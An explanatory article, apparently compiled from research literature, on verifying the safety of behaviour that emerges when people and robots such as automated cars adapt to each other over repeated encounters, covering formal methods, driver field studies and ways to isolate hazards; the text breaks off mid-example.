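# Safety verification of emergent behaviours in repeated human-robot adaptation

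## Repeated human-robot adaptation and what verification means

In repeated human-robot adaptation, people and robots that meet many times change how they act toward one another. This happens wherever a robot regularly meets the same people, such as in an office corridor, on a factory line or on a commuter route. Safety verification means showing that a system cannot do a specified harmful thing, or does it only very rarely. Engineers have well-developed methods for verifying a machine whose behaviour and surroundings stay fixed. Repeated adaptation is harder to verify because the person and the robot both keep changing, each partly in response to the other.

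### The merging car

An automated car that joins the same motorway at the same junction every weekday morning will meet many of the same commuters again and again. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues studied almost exactly this situation in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026). On the first morning, the car edges across and a driver makes room. Over the following weeks, that driver forms a view of the car. If it always hangs back, the driver may stop making room. If it keeps pushing in, the driver may start to brake early or may accelerate to shut it out, as Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues describe in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025). The car's behaviour may also change if its makers have programmed it to adjust to how earlier merges went.

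An encounter is a single bounded interaction between a person and a robot, such as a merge in traffic, the handover of a tool or a shift on a production line. Repeated adaptation takes place over many encounters. In mutual adaptation, the person and the robot each change how they act in response to the other. This can produce emergent behaviour, a lasting pattern that nobody could predict from either one alone.

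### Two time scales

Positions and speeds change within an encounter, which lasts seconds, while the driver's strategy and the car's settings change between encounters, over days or months. In Mun and colleagues' simulations, the two cars returned to their starting positions before each of 20 merges, but the simulated driver's inner state carried over from one merge to the next.

Three symbols are enough to write this down.

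| Symbol | Stands for | In the merging case | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | physical state | positions and speeds of both cars | within an encounter |
| h | the person's strategy | how readily the driver makes room | between encounters |
| r | the robot's parameters | how assertively the car merges | between encounters |

Let t count the moments within an encounter and k count the encounters. During encounter k the robot picks an action u that depends on x and r, the person picks an action v that depends on x and h, and the two actions together move the physical state:

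xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, vₜ), with uₜ = π(xₜ, rₖ) and vₜ = ρ(xₜ, hₖ)

When the encounter ends it leaves a record, τₖ, of everything that happened in it. The person and the robot each update from that record:

hₖ₊₁ = g(hₖ, τₖ)

rₖ₊₁ = ℓ(rₖ, τₖ)

The system is coupled because the record depends on both h and r. A change in the car's settings alters the next merge, which shifts the driver's strategy, which in turn alters the merge after that. This notation is a simplification, because people also react within an encounter. Mun and colleagues therefore split the driver's inner state into a fast part and a slow part. The fast part is how the driver weighs progress against collision avoidance, which can change mid-merge. The slow part is how the driver sees the car, on a scale from 0 (assertive) to 1 (defensive).

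In a simplified version of their set-up, h is the slow number, and after each merge it moves a quarter of the way toward 1 if the car gave way or toward 0 if it pushed in. Mun and colleagues use the same rate but apply it at every time step instead of once per merge. The car gives way by default and pushes in on any morning when h is above 0.7, which is one of the two triggers in their switching controller. If h starts at 0.5, the car gives way on the first two mornings, and h rises to 0.63 and then 0.72. On the third morning the car pushes in and h drops to 0.54. The car gives way on the next two mornings, which brings h to 0.65 and then 0.74, and it pushes in again on the sixth.

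The car and driver now repeat a three-day cycle that neither rule specifies, and the car pushes in on exactly the mornings when the driver most expects it to give way. Real drivers are far less predictable, but the arithmetic shows how two updates that look harmless can combine to produce behaviour that nobody designed.

### Safety and liveness

Verifying the car requires first stating what it must and must not do. Computer scientists divide such requirements into safety and liveness properties, a distinction that goes back to Leslie Lamport in 1977. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives the formal definitions used here, which treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of executions.

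A property is a safety property if every execution that violates it does so at some identifiable point, after which no continuation can satisfy the property. "The car never collides" is the standard example, since no later driving undoes a collision. A property is a liveness property if, however badly an execution has gone so far, some continuation still satisfies it. "The car eventually merges" is a liveness property, because a car that has waited an hour may still find a gap. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

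A useful robot must both stay safe and complete its task. Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction*, point out that the safest way to join a highway is to wait until no other vehicle is near, which is unreasonable on a busy road. A car that never merges would avoid collisions with highway traffic but fail at its task.

Engineers usually write these requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of states. Among the papers that *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (2025) surveys, 90 state their properties in ordinary temporal logic and another 21 in a probabilistic version. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) lists G ("always") and F ("eventually") among the most useful operators. The requirement on the merging car becomes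 G(no collision) ∧ F(merged).

The distinction matters in practice once encounters repeat. "The driver and the car eventually settle into a pattern of smooth merges and stay there" has the form FG, "from some point on, always". That makes it a liveness property, so no finite run of mornings can refute or confirm it. Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. "The car merges within ten seconds" is a safety property because it is false if the car still hasn't merged at eleven seconds. To make a claim about a long relationship checkable, it therefore helps to name a bad event, such as a gap below some number of metres, and require that it never happen at any merge.

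When people are involved, it is often impossible to prove that a bad event will never happen. A weaker safety property can instead put an upper limit on the event's probability. A single collision does not refute such a property, so checking it requires either statistics or a probabilistic model of the driver.

### Four ways of gaining confidence

Kress-Gazit and colleagues sort the available techniques into four approaches, listed from most to least exhaustive. The less exhaustive techniques establish less, but they take less computation, don't need as crude a model of the world, and can handle more complex and realistic systems.

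Synthesis is the most exhaustive approach. An engineer writes the specification and an algorithm generates a controller that satisfies it, so the controller is correct by construction, relative to the model. For the merging car, the algorithm needs a model of what the other driver might do at each moment. Tumova and colleagues describe work that treats the human as an adversary, as a collaborator or as an agent with uncertain behaviour. The guarantee holds only under the assumption the designer chooses.

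Formal verification at design time starts from an existing controller. Model checking and reachability analysis explore every state the modelled system can reach, while theorem proving derives the property from axioms. The result is either a proof that the property holds in every behaviour of the model or a counterexample, which is a run that ends in the bad event. The engineer can use a counterexample to repair the design or the specification.

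A runtime monitor is a program that checks during operation whether a property still holds. Kress-Gazit and colleagues call monitoring the most lightweight way to bring formal methods into a design, because it only detects failures or deviations, without changing the design. The robot can then shut down or switch to a safe mode. However, a monitor examines only the current run.

Testing, especially in simulation, can handle the most complex systems and the most realistic behaviour. Engineers measure its coverage, which is the variety of situations tested. Testing gives no formal guarantee, however good the coverage, because it checks only a sample of the possible behaviours.

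Kress-Gazit and colleagues conclude that practice needs a combination of methods, and recent work combines them. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) presents a runtime monitor for robots that share a workspace with people and proves it correct in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The monitor uses the distance between person and robot, the robot's speed and the contact force to grade the situation as safe, warning, danger or emergency. It then selects the mildest response that the safety policy allows at that grade, ranging from carrying on to an emergency stop. The proofs establish that the monitor never lets the robot carry on when the policy forbids it.

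They do not establish that the thresholds are right. Rashid leaves that judgment to whoever installs the system. The thresholds are also static, so a worker who has learned over 500 shifts to reach in just outside the stopping distance is subject to the same thresholds as a newcomer on the first day.

### Guarantees that rest on an assumption about the driver

All four approaches need some description of what the person may do. Assume-guarantee reasoning makes that description explicit. Engineers prove that the system is safe if its inputs, here the person's actions, satisfy a stated assumption. Phan-Minh, Cai and Murray (2019), in *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles*, write this as a pair (A, G), where A is the set of behaviours the car assumes of its surroundings and G is how the car must behave as long as its surroundings keep to A. They argue that guarantees for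 one agent with no assumption about the others are "ill-posed". Even a very cautious analysis needs some limit on how hard the car behind can accelerate.

*Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (2020) considers an automated car that joins a freeway from an on-ramp. The analysis assumes that when the car in front slows down, the driver behind responds after a reaction time of 2.5 seconds, a cautious figure from American road-design specifications. It also assumes that all vehicles can brake equally hard.

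Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second and the automated car has to brake fully just after it merges. The two braking distances cancel, so the gap must cover only the distance the follower travels before reacting, which is 30 × 2.5 = 75 metres. If the follower holds a steady speed until reacting, and reacts within 2.5 seconds, a gap of more than 75 metres guarantees that the cars do not touch.

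After a few months, the commuter behind has become frustrated with the car and now accelerates whenever it signals. If the commuter accelerates at one metre per second squared during the reaction time, and both cars brake at six metres per second squared, the gap has to be about 91 metres. The car still accepts 75 metres. The proof is still mathematically valid, but the guarantee no longer holds because the proof's assumption is now false, even though the car has no fault and its software has not changed.

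A wider assumption would cover the impatient commuter, but the more behaviour A allows, the larger the gap the car must wait for, and at rush hour it may never get one. A narrow assumption keeps the car useful, but the guarantee may no longer hold if people change their habits.

The difficulty is smaller among automated vehicles. *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) shows that assume-guarantee contracts for separate driving situations, such as merging, can together establish safety for a whole set of coordinated vehicles. Engineers can build every vehicle in such a set to meet its contract, but commuters have not agreed to any contract.

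Standards bodies have started to write down the assumptions. In 2022, IEEE's working group on the behavioural safety of automated driving published a standard with a minimum set of assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users. Its 2024 companion gives guidance on how developers should update those assumptions as a scenario unfolds. The guidance covers updates within an encounter (over t), not from one encounter to the next (over k). The group states that neither document guarantees the safety of the overall system.

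### The 2020 research agenda

The question of what happens to such guarantees over many encounters has a fairly clear starting point in a 2019 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. The seminar brought together researchers in human-robot interaction and formal methods. Fifteen researchers, led by Hadas Kress-Gazit of Cornell University, released the resulting paper in June 2020 and published it in *Communications of the ACM* in September 2021. The paper is a research agenda, with no new method or experiment, and is built around three difficulties that people pose for formal methods: writing specifications for good interaction, dealing with human adaptation, and handling differences between people.

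Kress-Gazit and colleagues observe that people become less cautious operators of machines as they grow familiar with them, cutting corners and leaving less room around obstacles. Any model of the interaction must therefore capture this change, which happens over several timescales at once, from fatigue over a day to gains or losses in ability over months. They ask three questions about this change.

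The first question is which mathematical structures can capture non-stationary models, whose own rules shift over time. In the notation above, this means working out what form the update g should take and how to fit several time scales into it. They suggest looking at how people build conventions with each other through repeated conversation.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues next ask how a robot can detect a person's adaptation and reason about it. The robot observes v and has to infer h, and the evidence can be ambiguous. A person who gives less control input may have come to trust the robot's autonomy, or may be tired. They call for runtime verification algorithms that can detect such a shift and influence the interaction.

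The last question concerns feedback loops, in which g and ℓ act on each other. Such loops can lead to a desirable or an undesirable equilibrium, where neither side has a reason to change its behaviour given the other's. The paper conjectures, without data, that driving cultures may be a human example, differing around the world because drivers in each place have adapted to one another for years. It therefore proposes to study repeated interactions over the long term and to "verify the safety of the resulting emergent behaviors".

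That task is still open. In their 2026 overview, Tumova and colleagues list "handling human adaptation" among the opportunities for formal synthesis, citing the Kress-Gazit paper. This suggests that no standard method has emerged since that paper, though one line in an overview of robot planning is weak evidence about a whole field.

### Many names, many settings

Part of the reason may be that the relevant work goes by several names. For *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024) searched three databases for papers published before January 2024 in which people and artificial agents adapt to each other. Of 77 papers, they counted 26 that use "mutual adaptation", 19 "co-adaptation", 17 "co-learning", 13 "mutual learning" and 9 "co-evolution". Those figures add up to more than 77, so some papers must use more than one term. The counts are rough, since Kumar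 and colleagues give the total as 77, 82 and 92 in different places. The labels are also unreliable, since some papers that use the word "mutual" describe adaptation on one side only.

The reviewed studies vary as much in setting as in terminology. Their settings include waiter robots in a virtual restaurant, a person and a robot carrying a table together, rehabilitation devices, air-cargo logistics, simulated search and rescue, and interfaces that read brain signals. Most of the studies took place in laboratories, and many were small. Of the 77 studies, 15 had fewer than ten participants, and the review gives no participant numbers for 23.

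For verification, the measures used in these studies matter more than the studies' size. Kumar and colleagues group the performance measures under effectiveness, efficiency, accuracy and learning rate. Safety is not one of the groups, although one study of a motion controller recorded how often its subject tripped. Researchers have mostly asked whether mutual adaptation makes a team better at its task, but a team can get faster and more fluent while its safety margins shrink.

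Field studies fill little of the gap. According to *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026), most research on robots in public places looks at isolated encounters or pools encounters from different users, and little of it follows the same individuals across encounters. Without such records, nobody can estimate how h changes with k.

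## How people change their behaviour around a robot they meet often

The closest substitutes for such records are studies that follow the same people through a few dozen encounters or over a few weeks. Most involve driving, though researchers have also run multi-day tests with factory robots. In some driving studies, participants share the road with an automated car, as the commuter does at the junction. In others, they supervise the automated car from inside, and each trip counts as an encounter. Both kinds give some idea of how the person's strategy, h, changes over repeated encounters.

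Human-factors researchers use the term behavioural adaptation for changes in behaviour that follow the introduction of a technology. In *Mitigating undesirable emergent behavior arising between driver and semi-automated vehicle*, Melman, Beckers and Abbink (2020) define it narrowly, as undesirable changes that reduce the benefits the automation should bring, and regard it as an important source of emergent behaviour. The term is more useful if it also covers helpful changes, since the same learning can make a person safer in one respect and less safe in another.

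### Four processes

At least four processes can change how a person acts around a familiar robot. The person learns to predict the robot, as a commuter might learn when a merging car will cut in. Trust may grow, so the person relies on the robot more and checks it less. In risk compensation, the person offsets a safety gain, for example by moving faster or paying less attention. Finally, a person who leaves a task to the robot for long enough may lose the skill to do it.

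These processes are easy to confuse because they can produce the same behaviour. A driver who looks away from the road more in the fourth week than in the first may have learned when the car needs help, or may trust it too much. The difference matters when modelling the update g. Learning to predict a robot should level off once the person knows the robot well, whereas risk compensation should depend on how much safety the robot adds. Loss of skill might not show until the robot fails and the person has to take over.

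### Learning to predict an automated car

The clearest evidence that people learn to predict a robot comes from an experiment by Sagheb and colleagues. Participants drove a simulated car near an automated one 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The researchers rewarded the automated car for slowing the participant down and penalised it for collisions.

The car's controller treated every encounter as a new Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower then chooses the best reply. The car was the leader, and the controller modelled the participant as a follower who would choose the reply that earned the most points. Participants did earn points for making progress, staying on the road and avoiding collisions, but the controller's model of them did not change between the first encounter and the last.

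Of 63 people recruited online, 45 passed a comprehension check. They watched an animation of the start of each encounter and chose from a menu whether to yield or pass. Another ten people drove in person with a steering wheel and pedals, and the researchers measured how far along the road each got in a fixed time.

Both groups yielded to the car less by the end. Across the three settings, online participants passed the car more often at their final encounter than at their first (Wilcoxon signed-rank test, Z = −5.798, p < .001). The change was clear on the highway (Z = −4.583) and at the intersection (Z = −3.838), but not at the roundabout (Z = −1.155, p = .248). Online participants had rarely yielded at the roundabout even at the start, perhaps because they thought they had right of way, so their yielding could not fall much further.

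The in-person drivers got further along the road in all three settings, and the change was clearest at the roundabout (paired t-test, t(9) = −5.6, p < .001). The pooled result, t(29) = −5.952, looks stronger than it is because it treats 30 pairs of measurements from only ten people as independent. The tests for each setting don't have this problem.

To rule out the possibility that people got further simply by becoming better at the simulator, the researchers had the in-person drivers practise without the automated car until they consistently reached expert scores. There was no comparison group that met a car that behaved differently, so the experiment shows that the car's influence faded but does not establish what people had learned. Sagheb and colleagues think the in-person drivers came to anticipate the car and avoid it, while the online participants learned to ignore it.

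The experiment measured yielding and progress but did not measure collisions. Even so, the assumption that the other driver will make room would have been weaker after 36 encounters than at the start. The data first appeared in Sagheb, Mun and colleagues' *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022). In response to them, the 2025 paper presents a framework that allows the robot's model of the person to change.

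### A month of attention reminders

Simulated encounters minutes apart may differ from daily life with a machine. Two field studies of partial automation in cars, by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit organisation, and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), come closer to daily life. Partial automation steers and controls speed, but the driver must keep watching the road.

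Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 as a personal car for a month. When Tesla's Autopilot detected no sign of an attentive driver, it showed a reminder. If the driver did not respond, the warnings escalated until the car slowed and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Participants drove 12,161 miles with the system on and received 3,858 reminders, 98% of which did not escalate past the initial stage.

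| Week | Initial reminders only, per 1,000 miles | Escalated warnings, per 1,000 miles | Lockouts (total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

Drivers had learned when to expect the reminders. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26% while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%. Mueller and colleagues conclude that lapses of attention became shorter and more frequent. In the seconds around each initial reminder, the share of time drivers had no hands on the wheel grew by 33 percentage points over the month. Time spent on activities unrelated to driving grew by 9 points, as did time spent looking away from both the road and the car's display.

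An engineer who tracked only the escalated warnings would have seen steady improvement. A requirement of "fewer than five escalated warnings per 1,000 miles" would have been met every week, by a growing margin. Drivers had become better at responding to the system, but they paid less attention to the road around the time of the reminders. The initial reminders are also an imperfect measure, since about half of them came when the driver already had a hand on the wheel.

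The study has no crash data to show whether the drivers became less safe. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) points out that longer lapses carry a higher crash risk, so replacing long lapses with short ones could help. But short lapses can become so frequent that the moments of attention between them are of little use.

The study's measurements also have clear limits. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. The researchers examined behaviour only around the reminders, not over whole trips, and video of where drivers were looking was unusable for about a third of the initial reminders. The participants were also new to the car, so some of the change may reflect their getting used to it.

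### Trust, and a group that started out distracted

In the other field study, *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent Volvo S90s with a system called Pilot Assist to 29 drivers in the Boston area for four weeks each. Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups by software version. The table gives the share of highway driving time each group spent on distracting manual tasks, such as eating, grooming or handling a phone.

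| Group | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Manual driving, weeks 1–2 | Manual driving, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| C (9 drivers) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% |

Groups A and B behaved as a theory of growing trust would predict. In the first fortnight they were cautious with the system and were distracted less of the time than in manual driving. In the second fortnight they relaxed. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the beginning and barely changed.

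Group C's drivers had the newest software, and the researchers recruited them under a different rule, which required at least 100 miles of highway commuting a week. Their training stressed the system's benefits, whereas the training for groups A and B stressed its limits. The study cannot separate the effects of these differences. It also cannot show whether group C adapted within the first few trips, because it compares only two-week blocks.

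The pattern in groups A and B is also less certain than the percentages make it seem. In the second fortnight, group A used Pilot Assist on the highway for 1.0 hour in total and group B for 0.6 hours, so both figures come from very little driving. Only group B's overall rise was statistically significant (odds ratio 4.37, 95% interval 1.20 to 15.8). A previous paper had already reported the same pattern from an earlier version of group A's data, so only group B's results are new confirmation.

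A larger study complicates the explanation based on trust. In the AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* (2023), 30 drivers new to partial automation used it on their commutes for six to eight weeks. Over time, they received more system warnings and did more tasks unrelated to driving. But this second increase was not specific to automated driving, so the drivers may simply have grown comfortable in the car. The researchers asked about trust directly and, to their surprise, found no sign that it influenced drivers' attention or their intention to use the system.

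Tesla and Volvo have changed their systems since the fieldwork. The Volvo data date from 2016 to 2019, and the Teslas ran software from 2021 and 2022, when Autopilot monitored attention only through the steering wheel. The journal versions, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues' *Finding windows of opportunity* (2025) and Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues' *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), cover the same field trials. The weekly rates are therefore weak evidence of how drivers behave with the systems now on sale. The evidence that drivers learn how a safeguard works is likely to stay relevant for longer.

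### The dispute over risk homeostasis

Drivers who look at their phones because their car is safer may be compensating for the reduced risk. The boldest explanation for this is risk homeostasis theory, which the psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed in 1982. In his theory, drivers keep the risk they experience near a target level, as a thermostat keeps a room near a set temperature. If a new device lowered the risk, drivers would go faster or take less care until the risk returned to the target.

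Suppose, for example, that risk grows with the square of speed and that a device cuts the risk at every speed by 19%. If drivers respond by going 11% faster, the new risk is 0.81 × 1.11² times the old one, which is almost no change. On this view, a safety device brings no lasting benefit unless it also changes the level of risk drivers aim for.

Wilde relied heavily on work from the early 1960s by Taylor. Taylor had 12 people drive 100 kilometres on roads near London while instruments recorded the electrical response of their skin, a sign of tension. The average response on a stretch of road had almost no correlation with the average speed there (r = −0.04). Taylor concluded that drivers adjust their speed to keep the apparent risk constant, but he admitted that the response might have stayed constant because it was unrelated to the risk of driving.

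Fuller proposed instead that drivers regulate the difficulty of the task. In 1938 Gibson and Crooks suggested that drivers try to stay in the middle of a "field of safe travel", the set of paths open to the car. Later researchers turned this into a measurable safety margin, the time a car would take to cross the lane edge if the driver held the wheel still.

Melman, Abbink and colleagues (2018), in *What determines drivers’ speed?*, compared the three ideas in one simulator experiment. They argued that a quantity which drivers regulate must pass two tests. It should stay constant when drivers can choose their speed, because they are adjusting their speed to hold it steady. It should also change with the conditions when the speed is fixed, because then drivers can't compensate. The researchers combined both tests in a single score:

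score = (W₁₃₀ + W₉₀ + W_Δ) / 3 − W_self

Each W measures how similarly a quantity ranks the driving conditions across participants, on a scale from 0 to 1. W₁₃₀ and W₉₀ compare lane widths at fixed speeds of 130 and 90 kilometres per hour, W_Δ compares the two speeds, and W_self compares lane widths when participants choose their own speed. A perfect candidate scores 1, and random data score about 0.

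The 24 participants drove a simulated car 1.8 metres wide in lanes between 2.0 and 3.6 metres wide. When free to choose their speed, they adjusted it to the lane width, averaging 92 kilometres per hour in the narrowest lane and 148 in the widest. Their skin response, which scored 0.01, stayed nearly constant, as Taylor had found. But it stayed just as constant when speed was fixed at 130 kilometres per hour, even though participants then spent 26% of the time outside the narrowest lane and almost none outside the widest.

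Self-reported effort scored 0.06 and the time to cross the lane edge scored 0.17. The best result, 0.43, came from how often drivers reversed the direction of the steering wheel, a measure not proposed in any of the three theories. Nobody faces real danger in a simulator, so these results undermine Taylor's evidence more than they refute Wilde. Drivers do compensate, but no measured quantity yet reliably predicts how much.

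### Steering support that led to speeding

An earlier experiment found compensation with an assistance system, and a way to prevent it. Melman, de Winter and Abbink (2017), in *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?*, tested a steering wheel that gently pushes the driver's hands toward the right course. Earlier simulator studies had found that such support improves lane keeping, but most of them had held the car's speed constant, which removed one of the main ways a driver can respond to the support.

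In the new experiment, 24 people chose their own speed on a simulated road with a single lane 2.2 metres wide and cones along both edges. They drove for about 13 minutes in each of four conditions, including practice.

| Condition | Mean speed (km/h) | Time above 125 km/h | Time outside the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 105.7 | 9.8% | 7.2% |
| Continuous support | 113.3 | 23.8% | 3.4% |
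| Continuous support that fades at high speed | 106.4 | 5.3% | 3.3% |
| Support only near the lane edge | 108.3 | 13.4% | 3.9% |

Continuous support raised the average speed by about 7 kilometres per hour. In the fading version, the steering force decreased linearly from full strength at 125 kilometres per hour to zero at 130 and above. The researchers chose this range from pilot runs, not from a legal speed limit. With the fading version, participants drove no measurably faster than without support and still kept to the lane better.

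The result is striking because the support rarely faded. Participants spent about 95% of the time below 125 kilometres per hour, where the two continuous versions were identical, and 14 of the 24 never exceeded that speed. The researchers had explained the fading in advance and had everyone feel it during practice, and knowing that the support would disappear seems to have been enough to produce the result.

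Drivers with continuous support drove faster but still spent about half as much time outside the lane as they did without support, which suggests that the higher speed offset only part of the benefit. The higher speed would be a disadvantage when something happens that the steering support cannot handle. If a car brakes at six metres per second squared, going from 105.7 to 113.3 kilometres per hour lengthens its braking distance from about 72 to 83 metres. The road in the experiment ended in a sharp bend, and one participant with continuous support entered it at 135 kilometres per hour and strayed 1.4 metres from the lane centre. Across all participants, though, lane keeping in the bend did not differ significantly between the conditions.

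The size of the effect outside this simulator is uncertain. An earlier study by Mars and colleagues found no significant difference in speed between 12 people who drove with steering support and 12 who drove without it, but drivers' speeds vary so much that comparing separate groups can easily miss a modest effect. However, the cones in this simulator and the red dot that marked every hit made the benefit of the support unusually obvious, which may have encouraged people to speed up.

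### When adaptation makes people safer

Some of the same learning is useful, because a commuter who can tell that the car is about to push in has more time to respond. Sagheb and colleagues suggest that robots can keep their influence over people by becoming less predictable, but this could also give people less time to respond.

People can also learn good habits from safeguards. In the Tesla study, lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, and the driver with the most lockouts began responding to them faster. Mueller and colleagues take this as evidence that a firm safeguard discourages the worst misuse, though it did not produce steady attention. People also adapt by choosing when to rely on a machine. Drivers in the AAA Foundation study used automation less when the driving was more demanding.

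A verifier who assumes that people only ever become more careless may therefore make the robot more cautious than it needs to be.

### Skill loss, longer periods and robots that learn

Of the four processes, loss of skill has the least evidence. Melman and colleagues mention it as a possible result of relying too much on automation, but none of these experiments measured it. To measure it, researchers would have to test how well people perform without the robot before and after a long period of use.

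The longest study lasted only eight weeks, and Mueller and colleagues say they do not know whether the behaviour they saw in the fourth week had settled. Apart from the 45 online participants, no study had more than 30 people. These samples are large enough to show that people change their behaviour, but far too small to estimate how often a rare and dangerous habit develops.

The machines in these studies did not learn from the people who used them. Autopilot received software updates and Pilot Assist changed between groups of drivers, but the manufacturers made those changes. In the 36-encounter experiment, the car solved the same game from scratch every time. The data therefore show the human's h changing while the robot's r stays fixed or changes for outside reasons. If that car had also learned from each encounter, it might have stopped trying to slow people down, or pushed harder as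 they stopped yielding.

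## Hazards that arise from the pair and not from either member

If the car had learned to push harder as drivers stopped yielding, the drivers might have learned to hold their ground more firmly. Both could then have ended up leaving each other less room than they would leave anyone else. An engineer inspecting the car would find its software working as written, and an instructor riding with the drivers would find nothing unusual.

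### A definition for repeated encounters

In a 2020 position paper presented at a workshop of the Robotics: Science and Systems (RSS) conference, Melman and colleagues describe emergent behaviour as behaviour that nobody can fully predict from understanding the individual agents. They say it depends on the driver, the algorithms, the interaction design and the surroundings, and is often unexpected and undesired. According to RSS's *Emergent Behaviors in Human-Robot Systems* (2020), such behaviours form through repeated, long-term interaction, and many help with the task.

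Fromm's *Types and Forms of Emergence* summarises the philosopher David Chalmers's distinction between strong and weak emergence. Nobody could deduce a strongly emergent phenomenon from the laws of its parts, even in principle, whereas a weakly emergent one is only unexpected given those laws. If the habits of people and robots were strongly emergent, no proof that started from models of the two could cover them, but no evidence so far suggests that they are.

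An emergent behaviour was defined earlier as a lasting pattern that nobody could predict from the person or the robot alone. This definition is a better basis for verification than surprise, because a hazard is just as dangerous after an engineer has foreseen it. Someone who studies both the person and the robot, and how each responds to the other, may be able to predict the pattern exactly.

### Holding one side fixed

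An engineer who finds a worrying pattern in a month of logs can test whether it arises from the pair by repeating the month, in simulation or in a new trial, with only one side able to learn. In one run, the robot's parameters r stay at their starting value while the person's strategy h keeps changing. In a separate run, h stays fixed and r changes.

| With the robot's learning off | With the person's learning off | Likely source of the pattern |
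|---|---|---|
| Disappears | Disappears | Mutual adaptation |
| Remains | Disappears | The person adapts to the robot's fixed behaviour, or changes for unrelated reasons |
| Disappears | Remains | The robot adapts to habits the person already had |
| Remains | Remains | A robot fault, an existing human habit or an outside cause |

Psychologists have long used a related method. *Social implications arise in embodied music cognition research* describes an experiment in which four two-month-old infants saw their mothers on closed-circuit television. The infants looked at their mothers significantly less during a replay than when the mothers were responding live. In *Adaptability and Diversity in Simulated Turn-taking Behaviour*, simulated agents took turns with a recording of their partner, and the turn-taking sometimes broke down when the researchers added noise to the recording.

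Replaying a recorded partner removes more than the test requires because the recording cannot react at all, whereas a driver with fixed habits still brakes when a car cuts in. Some patterns persist when learning stops but disappear against a recording, because they come from reactions within a single encounter, as when two pedestrians keep stepping to the same side.

*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 51 people shared control of a robot. One version of the robot always moved toward the best goal for the task, and another helped people reach whatever goal they preferred. An adaptive version insisted on the best goal only with people who seemed willing to change. It led to significantly better results than following people's preferences did, and people still trusted it. However, the versions differed in the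 robot's goal as well as in whether it adapted. To isolate the effect of mutual adaptation, researchers would need to compare the adaptive robot with an identical one whose updates are off, which is easy to arrange.

Behaviour that arises from the pair is hard to isolate because experimenters cannot switch off a person's learning. In *Human-Machine Co-Learning* (van Zoelen, 2025), 24 people each worked eight times with a learning virtual robot to free an earthquake victim. The robot appeared to learn somewhat different strategies with people who adapted to it than with people who did not, but van Zoelen did not test the difference statistically. It was also unclear which behaviour came from the individuals and which from their interaction. The thesis suggests using a simulated person who follows fixed rules as a baseline. Another option is to give the robot a new partner at every encounter,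 so that it never meets anyone who has adapted to it.

Few studies have the data for such comparisons. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews 50 works on people and AI systems in general. In 23 of them neither side adapts, in 20 only one side does, and in 7 both do.

### Faults, slips and outside causes

A robot can have a fault that doesn't depend on any history of interaction with a particular person. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo's robotaxis entered closed freeway lanes at least eight times between 1 October and 6 November 2026. Three more entered closed lanes within days of a software update meant to reduce the problem, and the company recalled over 4,400 cars. A car that fails to recognise a closed lane can do so on its first trip, whoever is driving nearby, so this pattern would remain even if all learning were switched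 off.

A one-off human error, such as a driver sneezing and swerving toward the car, can be dangerous but does not meet the definition because it does not form a lasting pattern. Repeated errors are worth testing because a driver who makes the same mistake every week may be responding to something the car does.

An outside cause can change how a robot and a human interact even if neither has adapted to the other. If roadworks shorten a slip road, gaps between an automated car and a human driver will shrink even if they have never interacted before. Comparison runs must therefore include the roadworks, or the engineer will mistake the effect of the shorter slip road for adaptation.

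### An invented example: shrinking clearance

This example is an illustration and describes no real robot. A worker and a robot arm share a bench, and each starts by leaving the other plenty of room. The designers have allowed for the two of them to give up 12 centimetres of clearance in total. Let e be the clearance in centimetres that the person has given up, and r the clearance that the robot has given up. Both start at zero, and each encounter changes them as follows:

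new e = 0.8e + br + 1

new r = 0.8r + be

The worker comes to see the arm's closeness as normal, and the arm's software treats the worker's closeness as a sign of comfort. Each side carries 80% of the distance it had previously given up into the next encounter, and the worker gives up one more centimetre each time through familiarity. The number b measures how strongly each side responds to the other.

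With b = 0, neither side responds to the other. The person's loss settles at 5, where the 20% regained at each encounter equals the new centimetre, and the robot's loss stays at 0. For other values of b, adding the two rules gives the total loss, s = e + r:

new s = (0.8 + b)s + 1

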